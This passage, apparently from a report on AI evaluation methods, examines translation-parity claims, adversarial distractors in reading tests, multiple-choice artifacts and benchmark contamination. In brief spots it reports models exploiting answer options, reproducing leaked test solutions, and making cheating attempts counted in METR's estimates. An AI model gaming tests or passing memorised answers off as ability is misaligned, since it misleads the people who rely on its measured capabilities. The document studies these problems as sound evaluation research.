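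The choice of judges mattered too. Two of Toral's five judges were professional translators, and three were bilingual researchers in language processing. The gap between the human translation and Microsoft's was nearly three times as wide in the professionals' judgments as in the researchers'. The professionals also agreed with each other more, scoring 0.254 against the researchers' 0.130, where 1 is perfect agreement. Both scores are low, so even the professionals often disagreed about which of two translations was better.

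Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested how context affects judgments of human and machine translations. They used only articles written in Chinese, and their judges were professional translators with an average of almost 14 years' experience. Four judges compared the translations for accuracy, and four others judged which was better English without seeing the Chinese. Each judge rated some single sentences in random order and some whole articles.

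Judges rating the accuracy of single sentences preferred the machine translation 50% of the time and the human translation 41% of the time, which is not a significant difference. When they rated whole articles, they preferred the machine 37% of the time and the human 52%, which is significant. So even with professional judges and texts originally written in Chinese, a significant difference in accuracy appeared only when the judges saw whole articles. Judges rating English style preferred the human translation in both cases.

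Judging translations one sentence at a time can hide errors. In a test-set article about a festival in Hong Kong, Microsoft's system called the event the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. Someone rating the style of the second sentence alone would have little reason to suspect a mistake. The human translator used the same name both times. Microsoft's system could not easily have done so, because it translated each sentence without seeing the others.

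Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, also counted errors. One of them, a native speaker of both languages, checked 150 sentences in context without knowing which translation was which. The translations were the output of Microsoft's system, the human translation that Microsoft had used, and a new human translation that the team had ordered from another agency.

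| Sentences (out of 150) with at least one | Microsoft's human translation | New human translation | Microsoft's system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error of any kind | 81 | 103 | 118 |
| Incorrect word | 51 | 52 | 85 |
| Missing word | 37 | 69 | 56 |
| Error in a name | 16 | 19 | 30 |
| Error in word order | 1 | 4 | 17 |

The professional translators made at least one mistake in more than half of the sentences. Machines were clearly worse at word choice and word order, but the new human translation left out more words than the machine did. The agency that produced it had edited the text heavily to make it read well, and lost some of the content in the process.

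These re-examinations were small, with four or five judges for most comparisons, and covered only news translated from Chinese into English. Results from a larger contest, WMT, support them for English to Czech. In 2018 the best system beat the human translation, although the organisers warned against calling this parity. In 2019 they switched to text originally written in English and showed judges its context, and the same system did significantly worse than the human translators. Läubli and colleagues report that the human lead was 11 to 22% when judges rated single passages, 24% when they rated passages in context, and 39% when they rated whole documents.

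In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, a 2021 Google study, Freitag, Foster and colleagues replaced overall ratings with lists of errors. Professional translators read whole documents translated by the top WMT 2020 systems and marked the errors in each passage, up to five. Errors add points, so lower scores are better. A major error, such as a mistranslation that changes the meaning, adds 5 points. A minor one, such as an awkward phrase, adds 1, and a small punctuation slip adds 0.1. A passage too garbled to analyse scores 25. For example, a passage with one mistranslated name and two awkward phrases scores 5 + 1 + 1 = 7.

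From Chinese to English, the two human translations scored 3.43 and 3.62, and the best machine scored 5.03. From English to German, the two ordinary human translations scored 0.75 and 0.91, and the best machine scored 2.02. In the contest, crowd workers had rated one of the Chinese-to-English human translations last of nine. They compared each translation with another human translation, not with the Chinese text.

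Freitag's team also had crowd workers and professionals rate the translations on the same seven-point scale. The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. For Chinese to English, the crowd workers ranked a machine first and one of the human translations seventh of ten. Crowd workers also gave lower ratings to a German version whose writers had deliberately used unusual wording, although the professionals rated it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations that are easy to check, which machines tended to produce.

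Microsoft's 2018 claim is therefore true when crowd workers rate single sentences, half of which were originally written in English, but the other tests contradict it. Freitag and colleagues judged that machine translation was still far from human parity in 2020. That may no longer hold in 2026, because language models can now read a whole article before translating it, which removes one of the 2018 system's biggest handicaps. A fair comparison with human translators would require professional judges, whole documents and source text that isn't itself a translation.

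### Answering questions about a paragraph

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, tests reading with questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. The answer is a phrase in the paragraph, and the main measure, F1, gives partial credit for overlapping words:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the system's words that are in the correct answer, and R is the share of the correct answer's words that the system gave. If the correct answer is "Peyton Manning" and the system answers "quarterback Peyton Manning", P is 2/3, R is 1 and F1 is 0.8. If it answers "Eli Manning", P and R are both 1/2, so F1 is 0.5, even though that is a different person.

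*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) reported that the best system on SQuAD in mid-2017 scored 84.7% and people scored 91.2%. People who understand a paragraph can still lose F1 points by copying slightly different phrases from it, so the human score doesn't mean that they misunderstood 9% of the questions. It partly measures how closely people agree on where an answer begins and ends. In January 2018, the first systems slightly exceeded the human score on one of SQuAD's measures.

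Jia and Liang doubted that the systems understood what they read. They added to each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but neither answered it nor contradicted the correct answer. For example, if the question is which quarterback led two teams to several Super Bowls, the added sentence might say that another player led three teams to a different trophy. A person can see that this is irrelevant, but a system that looks for the sentence sharing the most words with the question may pick the wrong player.

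The 2019 review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* reports that such attacks cut the average F1 of 16 leading systems from 75% to 36%. Jia and Liang call the weakness "overstability". Researchers had already shown that alterations too small for people to notice could change an image classifier's answer. The reading systems had the opposite problem and kept matching words when the meaning had changed. The normal test couldn't expose this because its paragraphs rarely contained a sentence that looked like the answer but wasn't.

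These sentences were designed to fool machines, so the 36% is best read as evidence of how the systems found their answers, not as an estimate of how they would do on ordinary text. Still, real documents often mention several similar people, dates or events that a reader has to tell apart.

Later researchers built harder tests. According to *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019), one team varied the distracting sentences added to passages so that systems couldn't learn superficial clues for spotting them, and another wrote longer distractors closer to those in real reading exams. SQuAD 2.0 added questions that the paragraph does not answer, to test whether systems could tell when to give no answer. Other researchers got wrong answers from the systems by rewording questions without changing their meaning.

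The 2017 systems are long obsolete, but irrelevant text has continued to cause trouble for newer models, as with the maths problems mentioned earlier.

### How the baseline and the number of ratings decide the result

Hassan and colleagues compared their system with three human-made translations. Microsoft based its parity claim on the highest-scoring one (68.5), which it had ordered from professionals working from scratch. A version that people had made by correcting Google Translate's output scored 67.3. The official human translation from the 2017 contest, which Microsoft knew contained errors, scored 62.1. Sogou's system, which had won that contest, scored 62.3, not significantly different from the official translation. If Microsoft had used the official translation as its baseline, Sogou's system would already have reached human parity by Microsoft's definition.

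Toral and colleagues found grammatical errors and missing words even in Microsoft's human translation, and suspected that inexperienced translators had written it or had lightly corrected a machine's output. One English headline, about a loft in downtown Los Angeles that "gets a cozy makeover", had been translated into Chinese. When it was translated back into English, the human version didn't mention a loft but the machine's did, and both professional judges preferred the machine's version.

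Läubli and colleagues got a different result when they changed the human translator. Judges compared whole articles translated by the agency Microsoft had used and by a new agency, and found the first more accurate 64% of the time and the second 27% of the time. The machine translation was no longer significantly less accurate than the human one when compared with the new agency's work, because that work was less accurate than the original agency's. The judges still strongly preferred the new agency's English to the machine's. Läubli and colleagues recommend testing accuracy and style separately, and not editing the human translation so heavily for style that it loses content.

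The amount of data also matters, because this kind of parity claim depends on a test finding no significant difference. If each system gets n ratings with standard deviation s, the standard error of the difference between two averages is about s√(2/n), and a difference is significant if it exceeds roughly 1.96 times that. Microsoft rescaled its ratings so that s is close to 1. With its combined total of at least 1,827 ratings per system, the threshold is about 0.065. The human translation scored 0.220 and the corrected Google Translate version 0.141, so the human translation was significantly better. But with the roughly 600 ratings per system in a single round, the threshold is about 0.11, and a difference of 0.08 would not be significant. In two of the three rounds on the same sentences, the corrected version tied with the human translation.

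More ratings from the same crowd workers would not have fixed the other problems, because people who see one sentence at a time can't notice when a name is translated inconsistently. Professionals reading whole documents can notice this, but they cost more. Freitag and colleagues estimate that ranking systems reliably takes about 950 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English, where the errors are harder to judge.

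## How much of an exam score comes from the multiple-choice format?

Ranking translation systems reliably can take thousands of ratings from professional translators. A multiple-choice exam needs no raters because a program can check each answer against a key, which is one reason so many exams for language models, including MMLU, use the format. But the options normally include the right answer, and a model can sometimes pick it out without being able to produce it.

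Users seldom supply a list of possible answers. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, cite an analysis of shared ChatGPT conversations in which only 7.2% of requests resembled multiple-choice questions.

### What guessing adds

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses at random among n options on the rest. It gets 1/n of its guesses right, so its score S is

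S = k + (1 − k)/n

Solving for k gives

k = (nS − 1)/(n − 1)

If a model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer, a score of 70% implies that it knows 60% of the answers when each question has four options, and about 67% when each has ten. Guessing adds less to scores near the top of the scale. With four options, a score of 95% implies that the model knows about 93% of the answers.

Models can often do better than random guessing because they can rule out some options even when they don't know the answer. If a model can rule out two of the four options on every question it doesn't know, it guesses between the other two, so the formula applies with n = 2 and a score of 70% implies that it knows only 40% of the answers. On a ten-option test, the same score implies that it knows 40% if it can rule out eight options and 62.5% if it can rule out five.

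A k of 40% means that the model could answer an estimated 40% of the questions without seeing the options. It may still know something about the other 60%, because ruling out wrong options takes some knowledge.

### Answering with the question hidden

Researchers can hide the question and measure how often a model picks the right answer from the options alone. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) reports that language models given only the options beat a simple baseline in 11 of 12 cases, and that larger models tended to score higher.

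Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. On test items not used in training, it scored 39% for MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% for MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%.

MMLU-Pro, which was meant to be harder than MMLU, removed questions that most models found easy and raised the number of options from four to ten, using GPT-4 Turbo to write the extra wrong ones. The added options made random guessing less useful but seem to have introduced new cues. After correction for guessing with the formula above, the trained model scores 19% on MMLU and 34% on MMLU-Pro.

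These figures measure how much information the options contain, which may be more than a model uses in an ordinary exam. The same Qwen model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when Chandak and colleagues prompted it without training it first. Raman and colleagues also only prompted their models, and found that nearly all those without special training in step-by-step reasoning gained less from MMLU-Pro's options than from MMLU's. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, gained more from MMLU-Pro's options than the other models gained from MMLU's.

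Question writers can unintentionally hint at the right answer through the wrong options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to demonstrate a reaction that releases heat, with a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as the options. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could not see the question, chose the car engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model got the question wrong.

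Balepur and colleagues also tested 11 other models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. Given only the answer options, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The team read 180 of the explanations that three models wrote while answering ARC questions this way. In some, the model relied on superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In others, it recalled facts, rejected false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When models guessed the question and then chose the right option, their guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they chose a wrong option. Balepur and colleagues argue that a high score without the question doesn't prove that a test is faulty, since the score can come from knowledge that the test was meant to measure. However, a model's explanation may not reflect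 how it chose, and they treat the explanations as soft evidence.

One apparent remedy is to delete the questions that a model can answer without seeing the question text. Ovcharov (2026) tried this in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, using 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for appeal court judges. One question asks what a person under 14 may do independently. The right option is to perform minor everyday transactions, and one wrong option only replaces "minor" with "various". Someone who knows the wording of the law could choose between them without reading the question.

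Ovcharov showed the options to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 eight times in random orders and deleted the questions it got right at least five times. On the 8,128 that remained, Haiku scored 20.4%, below chance, but OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5%. After a correction for the models' preferred answer positions, four of the 18 models tested on the remaining questions did clearly better than chance: GPT-5.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other 14 were within about 3 points of chance. The exam is public, so models may have seen it in training, but Ovcharov checked and found no sign that they were recalling it.

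How well models do without seeing the question depends on how the options are written. On LEXam, a set of law exam questions, they did no better than chance, because options such as "i and iii" refer to statements in the question.

### Shuffling the options

Some models pick answers in certain positions more often, regardless of their content. In Ovcharov's test, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B answered A 92% of the time. It scored 29.2% without the question, but only because A was the right answer more often than any other letter.

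In an example from *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, was asked which type of energy a radiator gives off. It chose "heat" when that was option A, but it still answered A when "heat" was moved to B, C and D in turn.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, measured the largest effect that the order of the options could have on a model's score. They used the right answers to find the orders that gave the best and worst scores. GPT-4 scored 57% on MMLU's abstract algebra questions in the usual order, 80% with the most favourable orders and 27% with the least favourable. A random shuffle would not produce differences this large. On logic puzzles, where GPT-4 normally scored 92%, the gap between the best and worst scores was only 13 points. They suggest that position matters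 when a model is unsure between its top two or three options. For example, GPT-4 and an older model were both sensitive to the order of "overpriced" and "expensive" in a question about what most items in shops are even when they are on sale.

Smaller models' answers still depend on the order of the options in 2026. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) reports that shuffling the options of 20-option questions changed 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 11.0% of those from Google's Gemma 4 12B. Shuffling only the options that the models rated very unlikely still changed 15.3% and 6.0% of their answers, respectively.

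The strongest models are much steadier when the answer choices are shuffled. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found no position bias in any of eight models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Shuffling changed leading models' results on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions and small models' results on 25% to 30%. The small models gained about as many correct answers as they lost, so their overall scores hardly changed even though many individual results did.

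### Removing the right answer

In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the correct option in each question with "None of the other answers". A model can't get the mark by recognising a familiar answer and has to reject all the other options. They tested models on 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 from a private Spanish university entrance exam. On average, models lost 57% of their original score on MMLU and 50% on the private exam. They take the larger loss on the public test as a sign of contamination.

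*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, before and after replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked 100 altered questions, and the study used the 68 for which the new option was correct. All six models scored lower on the altered questions, by 9 to 38 percentage points.

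| Test | Model | Original score (%) | Score with the right option replaced (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | o3-mini | 89 | 65 |
| MMLU | DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72 | 60 |
| MMLU | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 |
| MMLU | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 | 9 |
| MedQA | o3-mini | 96 | 79 |
| MedQA | DeepSeek-R1 | 93 | 84 |
| MedQA | Llama 3.3 70B | 81 | 43 |

Both teams interpret the drops as evidence that models rely on memory or familiar patterns more than on reasoning. But the new wording itself probably causes part of the drop. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9% is well below the 25% it would get by guessing, so it must have been avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learn in training that "none of the others" is rarely correct. Some questions may also become flawed when their answer is removed, because exams often ask for the best of several reasonable options, and the next best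 may then be a fair answer. A clinician's check reduces this risk in the medical study, but that study has only 68 questions.

Raman and colleagues used a fairer version, with "none of the above" in every question but correct only as often as any other option. A DeepSeek R1 model with 70 billion parameters chose it 58% of the time when it was right and avoided it 94% of the time when it was wrong. The model was not simply avoiding the phrase, but it still often failed to detect that the right answer was missing.

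### Asking without options

Multiple-choice options let a model work backwards. If a question asks which x satisfies 3x² − 7x = 20 and offers 2, 3, 4 and 6, a model can try each number without knowing how to solve the equation. The options also help a model catch mistakes. Chandak and colleagues noticed that when a model's own answer was not among the options, it often tried again or checked each option.

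Raman and colleagues compared 27 models with and without options on 15 benchmarks. To allow for guessing, they calculated

E = A_options − [A_open + (1 − A_open)/n]

A_options is the model's accuracy with options and A_open is its accuracy without them. The part in square brackets is the guessing formula, with A_open as k. For example, a model that scores 60% without options should score 70% with four options if it guesses at random on the rest. If it scores 90% with options, E is 20 points.

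Before this correction, models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with answer options than without. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.3% without options, so adding them can't have raised its score by more than 23 points. In about 23% of the cases where reasoning models were right only with options, they had picked the option nearest to their own answer.

Strict grading may account for some of the gap, because a program checked the open answers and could have rejected correct ones. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) addressed this by accepting any calculated answer within 20% of the right number. Even with that margin, providing answer options raised scores by more than guessing would explain.

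Many exam questions, such as those that begin "Which of the following", make no sense without their options. Chandak and colleagues asked people to pick out questions specific enough to have one clear answer. This left 126 from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, and 493 from MMLU-Pro. Removing the options from the GPQA-Diamond questions lowered scores by more than 20%, and the best model they tested got 60%.

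Options can also make a model look worse than it is. *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long recordings, compared five commercial models' answers to the same questions with and without options. In 19% of cases a model succeeded only with options, and in 6% only without them. On one question, all five gave the right answer in their own words, but four chose a more dramatic wrong option when they saw the list. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) suggests that some apparent failures to judge how urgently a patient needs care arise when models turn their advice into an answer letter. The three models it examined processed the medical details in much the same way in both formats.

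### Can the format still rank models?

The American educator Frederick J. Kelly introduced multiple-choice questions in 1916 as a quick and objective alternative to grading essays. They have the same advantages for testing AI. If the format raises every model's score by a similar amount, the scores can still show which model is better.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested whether models rely on cues in the options. They used six sets of common-sense questions that models could often answer without seeing the question. From these they picked out pairs of questions that could share the same two options but had different answers, such as "the sun" for one and "the rain" for the other. A model that ignored the question would get exactly one of each pair right, so cues in the options could not help it. They found 820 such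 questions and compared the rankings of 12 models on these and the original tests.

They used Kendall's τ, the number of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 when the rankings are identical. Here it was 0.88 or 0.91, depending on how many worked examples the prompt contained. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so the rankings disagreed on only about three or four. This is good evidence that the models' ranks did not depend on cues in the options. But the new questions also had options, so the test could not detect differences in how well models eliminate options or work backwards from them.

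Model rankings can change when the answer options are removed. Chandak and colleagues compared 17 models on their filtered GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro questions. Some open models, including Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 27B, fell considerably in rank on one of the two tests, while small commercial chat models such as GPT-4o Mini rose. Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the study, thinks people should trust benchmark rankings more than scores.

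Cost is also a weaker reason to use multiple-choice tests than it used to be. In answer matching, the method that Chandak and colleagues recommend, a second model checks whether an open answer means the same as the official one. Recent models agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Answer matching cost no more than a multiple-choice test, because models write longer responses when they have options to consider. But it only works for questions with a clear answer, and the team did not test whether a model could fool the grader with vague or multiple answers. Raman and colleagues suggest keeping the multiple-choice format but showing the model the options only after it has reasoned about the question. For models that can then choose without reasoning again, this gave a good estimate of their scores on open questions.

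### Models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models are less sensitive to the order of the options, but they still score higher when given options. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on questions about the news in April 2026. Across 850 pairs of answers, they scored 86.9% with options and 70.2% to 71.1% without, depending on which of three models graded the open answers.

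Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, removed the answer options from GPQA-Diamond and had a panel of five models grade the responses. Every model tested was wrong on the same 12.7% of questions, so even picking the best model for each question would have given a score of no more than 87.3%. Such shared failures were rarer when the options were included, and Chen attributes this to the format, not the subject. Guessing probably accounts for part of the difference. If ten models guess independently among four options, the chance that all of them miss is about 6%.

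## What is a score worth when the test has leaked or become too easy?

Unlike multiple-choice options, which help every model that takes a test, contamination helps only models trained on the test's questions or answers. Outsiders can rarely check for it because few developers publish their training data.

### How test questions reach a model

The simplest way for a test to leak is for its questions to be copied directly into the training data. Language models train on vast amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks publish their questions and answers. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual precaution of deleting training documents that share long runs of words with the benchmark. This doesn't catch paraphrases. One GSM8K problem asks how many pages a man writes in a year if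 he sends 3-page letters to two friends twice a week. A problem asking how many loaves a baker sends out in a year if she sends 3 loaves to each of two shops twice a week has the same solution in different words. Some developers therefore also delete text that is close in meaning, using software that turns each passage into a list of numbers and compares the lists.

Answers to coding benchmarks often leak through public code. If a task asks a model to fix an old bug in an open-source program, the real fix is in the program's later versions, and the release notes may describe it.

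A model with web access can also look up an answer during the test. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that MathArena, which tests models on mathematics, takes some questions from recently published papers, so it doesn't let models search the web for those. FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, is mostly unpublished, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* treats web search as fair because the answers aren't online. Searching can still help. In an earlier comparison by Epoch AI, the only model with a search tool solved 14 FrontierMath problems that no other model had solved.

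### Ways to detect a leak

Anyone with access to the training data can search it for the test questions. Without it, researchers can measure how predictable a model finds the text of the test. Zhang and colleagues calculated

L = (1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here c is the number of characters in a question, and p is the probability the model assigns to each piece of text, xᵢ, given the pieces before it. L is close to zero if the model can predict nearly every word, and strongly negative if it predicts the text poorly. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they trained on, but a question with very ordinary wording also gets a high L.

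Another way to check for a leak is to compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its training data ends. Suppose a model scores 85% on the older questions and 60% on the newer ones. The newer ones may be harder, so testers can also score an older model trained before either set came out. If that model scores 50% and 40%, difficulty explains roughly 10 of the 25 points, and a leak might explain the other 15.

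A benchmark's owner can also keep some questions from developers. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch AI holds some back. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the easier problems that OpenAI could see and 42% of those held back. On Tier 4, the hardest level, it solved 25% of the visible problems and 55% of those held back. Neither difference is statistically significant. Tier 4 then had only 28 visible and 20 held-back problems in use, so this check could detect only a large leak.

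### GSM1k, a freshly written twin

The most direct check is to write a new test that closely matches the old one. Zhang's team at the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K, following the example of the rebuilt ImageNet test. People paid by the team wrote 2,108 problems in the same style without using a language model. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended solution, and the team discarded those where the answers disagreed. After a quality audit, 1,375 were left. The team kept the 1,205 whose answers best matched the size of GSM8K's, because larger numbers are harder for models, and called the result GSM1k.

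If GSM1k, the twin test, were accidentally harder than GSM8K, it would look as if GSM8K had leaked. To rule this out, the team showed 19 people sets of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k. The participants picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Another 14 people had 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could, and averaged 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. Two old models trained before GSM8K came out also showed little difference between the two tests, but this check is weak because one of them, GPT-2, got less than 1% right on either test.

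| Model | GSM8K (%) | GSM1k (%) | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8 |
| Math-Shepherd (Mistral 7B) | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | −6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6 |
| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 86.9 | 82.5 | −4 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 | +1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2 |
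| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7 | 83.5 | +4 |

For a model that scores 80%, chance alone could produce a difference of about 3 points between tests of this size, but the drops at the top of the table are larger. Nearly all the models in Microsoft's Phi family and Mistral's family did worse on the new problems, and so did some lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard. The strongest models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, did about equally well on both tests.

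The prompt affected some of these results. DeepSeek's 7B maths model scored 19% on GSM8K and 22% on GSM1k with the standard prompt, but 76% and 70% with a different one. The grading program marked answers in an unexpected format as wrong, which probably explains most of that jump. An early version of Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.5 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K with the standard prompt, and 3.5 points lower with the second. The overall pattern across model families stayed similar.

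Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the strongest models did about as well on the new problems as on the old ones. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have learned enough arithmetic that having seen the old problems no longer mattered. They lean toward the second, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no drop, and it seems unlikely that the company protected only its largest model from leaks. The models whose scores dropped could still do arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, solved half of the new problems, about as many as a Llama 2 model more than 25 times its size.

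Leaked questions don't seem to fully explain the drops. Scores did tend to drop more for models that predicted GSM8K's text better, but the rank correlation was moderate (0.36), with some striking exceptions. Math-Shepherd's score dropped 7 points although it predicted the text fairly poorly. Its developers had trained it with feedback on each step of a solution, which may have taught it how to solve GSM8K problems even if it was never trained on the test questions. The Llemma models predicted the text very well, but their scores hardly dropped. Their developers published the training data and found only a handful of GSM8K problems in it. Zhang and colleagues add that a developer can fit a model to a benchmark by collecting similar training data or by releasing whichever version scores best.

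### Two audits of coding benchmarks

SWE-bench tests whether models can solve real problems in open-source software. Each task comes from a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers merge or reject. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change. A program then runs tests that the model isn't shown. Some should pass only if the problem is solved, and others check whether the change broke anything.

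In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and selected 500 that seemed fair. It called this set SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported a new audit of 138 of those tasks, which OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

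- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required details the description didn't mention. One task could be solved in several ways, but the tests failed any solution that lacked a function called `get_annotation`.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for extra features. One pull request had fixed three problems, and the description covered only one of them.
- The other 5.1% had assorted faults.

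A model that solved every task except these 82 would score 83.6%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because o3 had trouble with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It also doesn't cover any faults in the other 362 tasks, which might include tests that are too easy to pass.

OpenAI first suspected a leak when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6 points on the benchmark. One required a parameter that the task description didn't mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the software version that had introduced the parameter, a detail from the project's release notes.

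To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. One judge model rated how much each of the three seemed to remember, another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away, and people reviewed the strongest cases. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so from a task's ID number alone. This is strong evidence that all three had seen some of the tasks in training. However, OpenAI published examples without saying how common they were, so nobody can tell how many points the leak added. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

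OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks and had shown rarer and milder leaks in OpenAI's checks. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI also estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

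In this audit, a program first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents that could run the code then examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of all tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). Some tests were too strict, and some descriptions were misleading or left out requirements. Other tests were so incomplete that an unfinished fix could pass. The engineers chose this last fault as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

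If 27.4% of tasks are broken, as one of the audit's two results suggests, sound tasks can account for at most 72.6 points of the 80.3% score, so at least 7.7 points must come from broken tasks. With the engineers' count, that minimum is 14.4 points. The model may have passed broken tasks by guessing a requirement that the description left out, submitting a poor fix that the tests failed to catch, or having seen the original solution. Even when the tests are sound, a project's maintainers might not accept the code.

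A score can also depend on how testers count cheating. METR (2026), a nonprofit, estimates the length of task an AI model can complete half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, 71 hours if METR discards them, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of these estimates robust.

### Why the last errors are often the test's fault

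A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe how much a single question helps to tell the best models apart with the formula

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z, from 0 to 1, is how far the question has leaked or developers have trained models toward it. The function φ is largest when θ equals c, because a question doesn't separate models if all of them or none of them can answer it. As models improve, only the hardest questions remain useful, and new ones cost more because fewer people can write them.

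Esposito and Zhang expect hard questions to leak less, because specialists write them and fewer copies circulate. The SWE-bench Verified audit is a counterexample, since the tasks that GPT-5.2 shouldn't have been able to solve were among the hardest for other models.

Faulty questions also make up more of the errors as models improve. Suppose a share b of the questions is so faulty that a model always loses the mark, and the model answers a share a of the others correctly. The share of its errors that come from faulty questions is

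b / [b + (1 − b)(1 − a)]

If 5% of the questions are faulty and a model is marked wrong on all of them, they cause about 10% of its errors when it gets half of the sound questions right. That share rises to 34% for a model that gets 90% of the sound questions right, and to 84% for one that gets 99% right. The last model scores 94% overall. A rival that scores 95% may only have guessed the expected answers to some faulty questions, or seen them beforehand.

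Epoch AI corrected or deleted 42% of the original 350 problems in its FrontierMath benchmark. In January 2026, Epoch reported problems with two Tier 4 questions, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In May, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. Epoch released a corrected version a month later. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones. These changes affected 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems. Scores rose after the correction, but the models' ranking stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news digest that passes on Epoch's posts.

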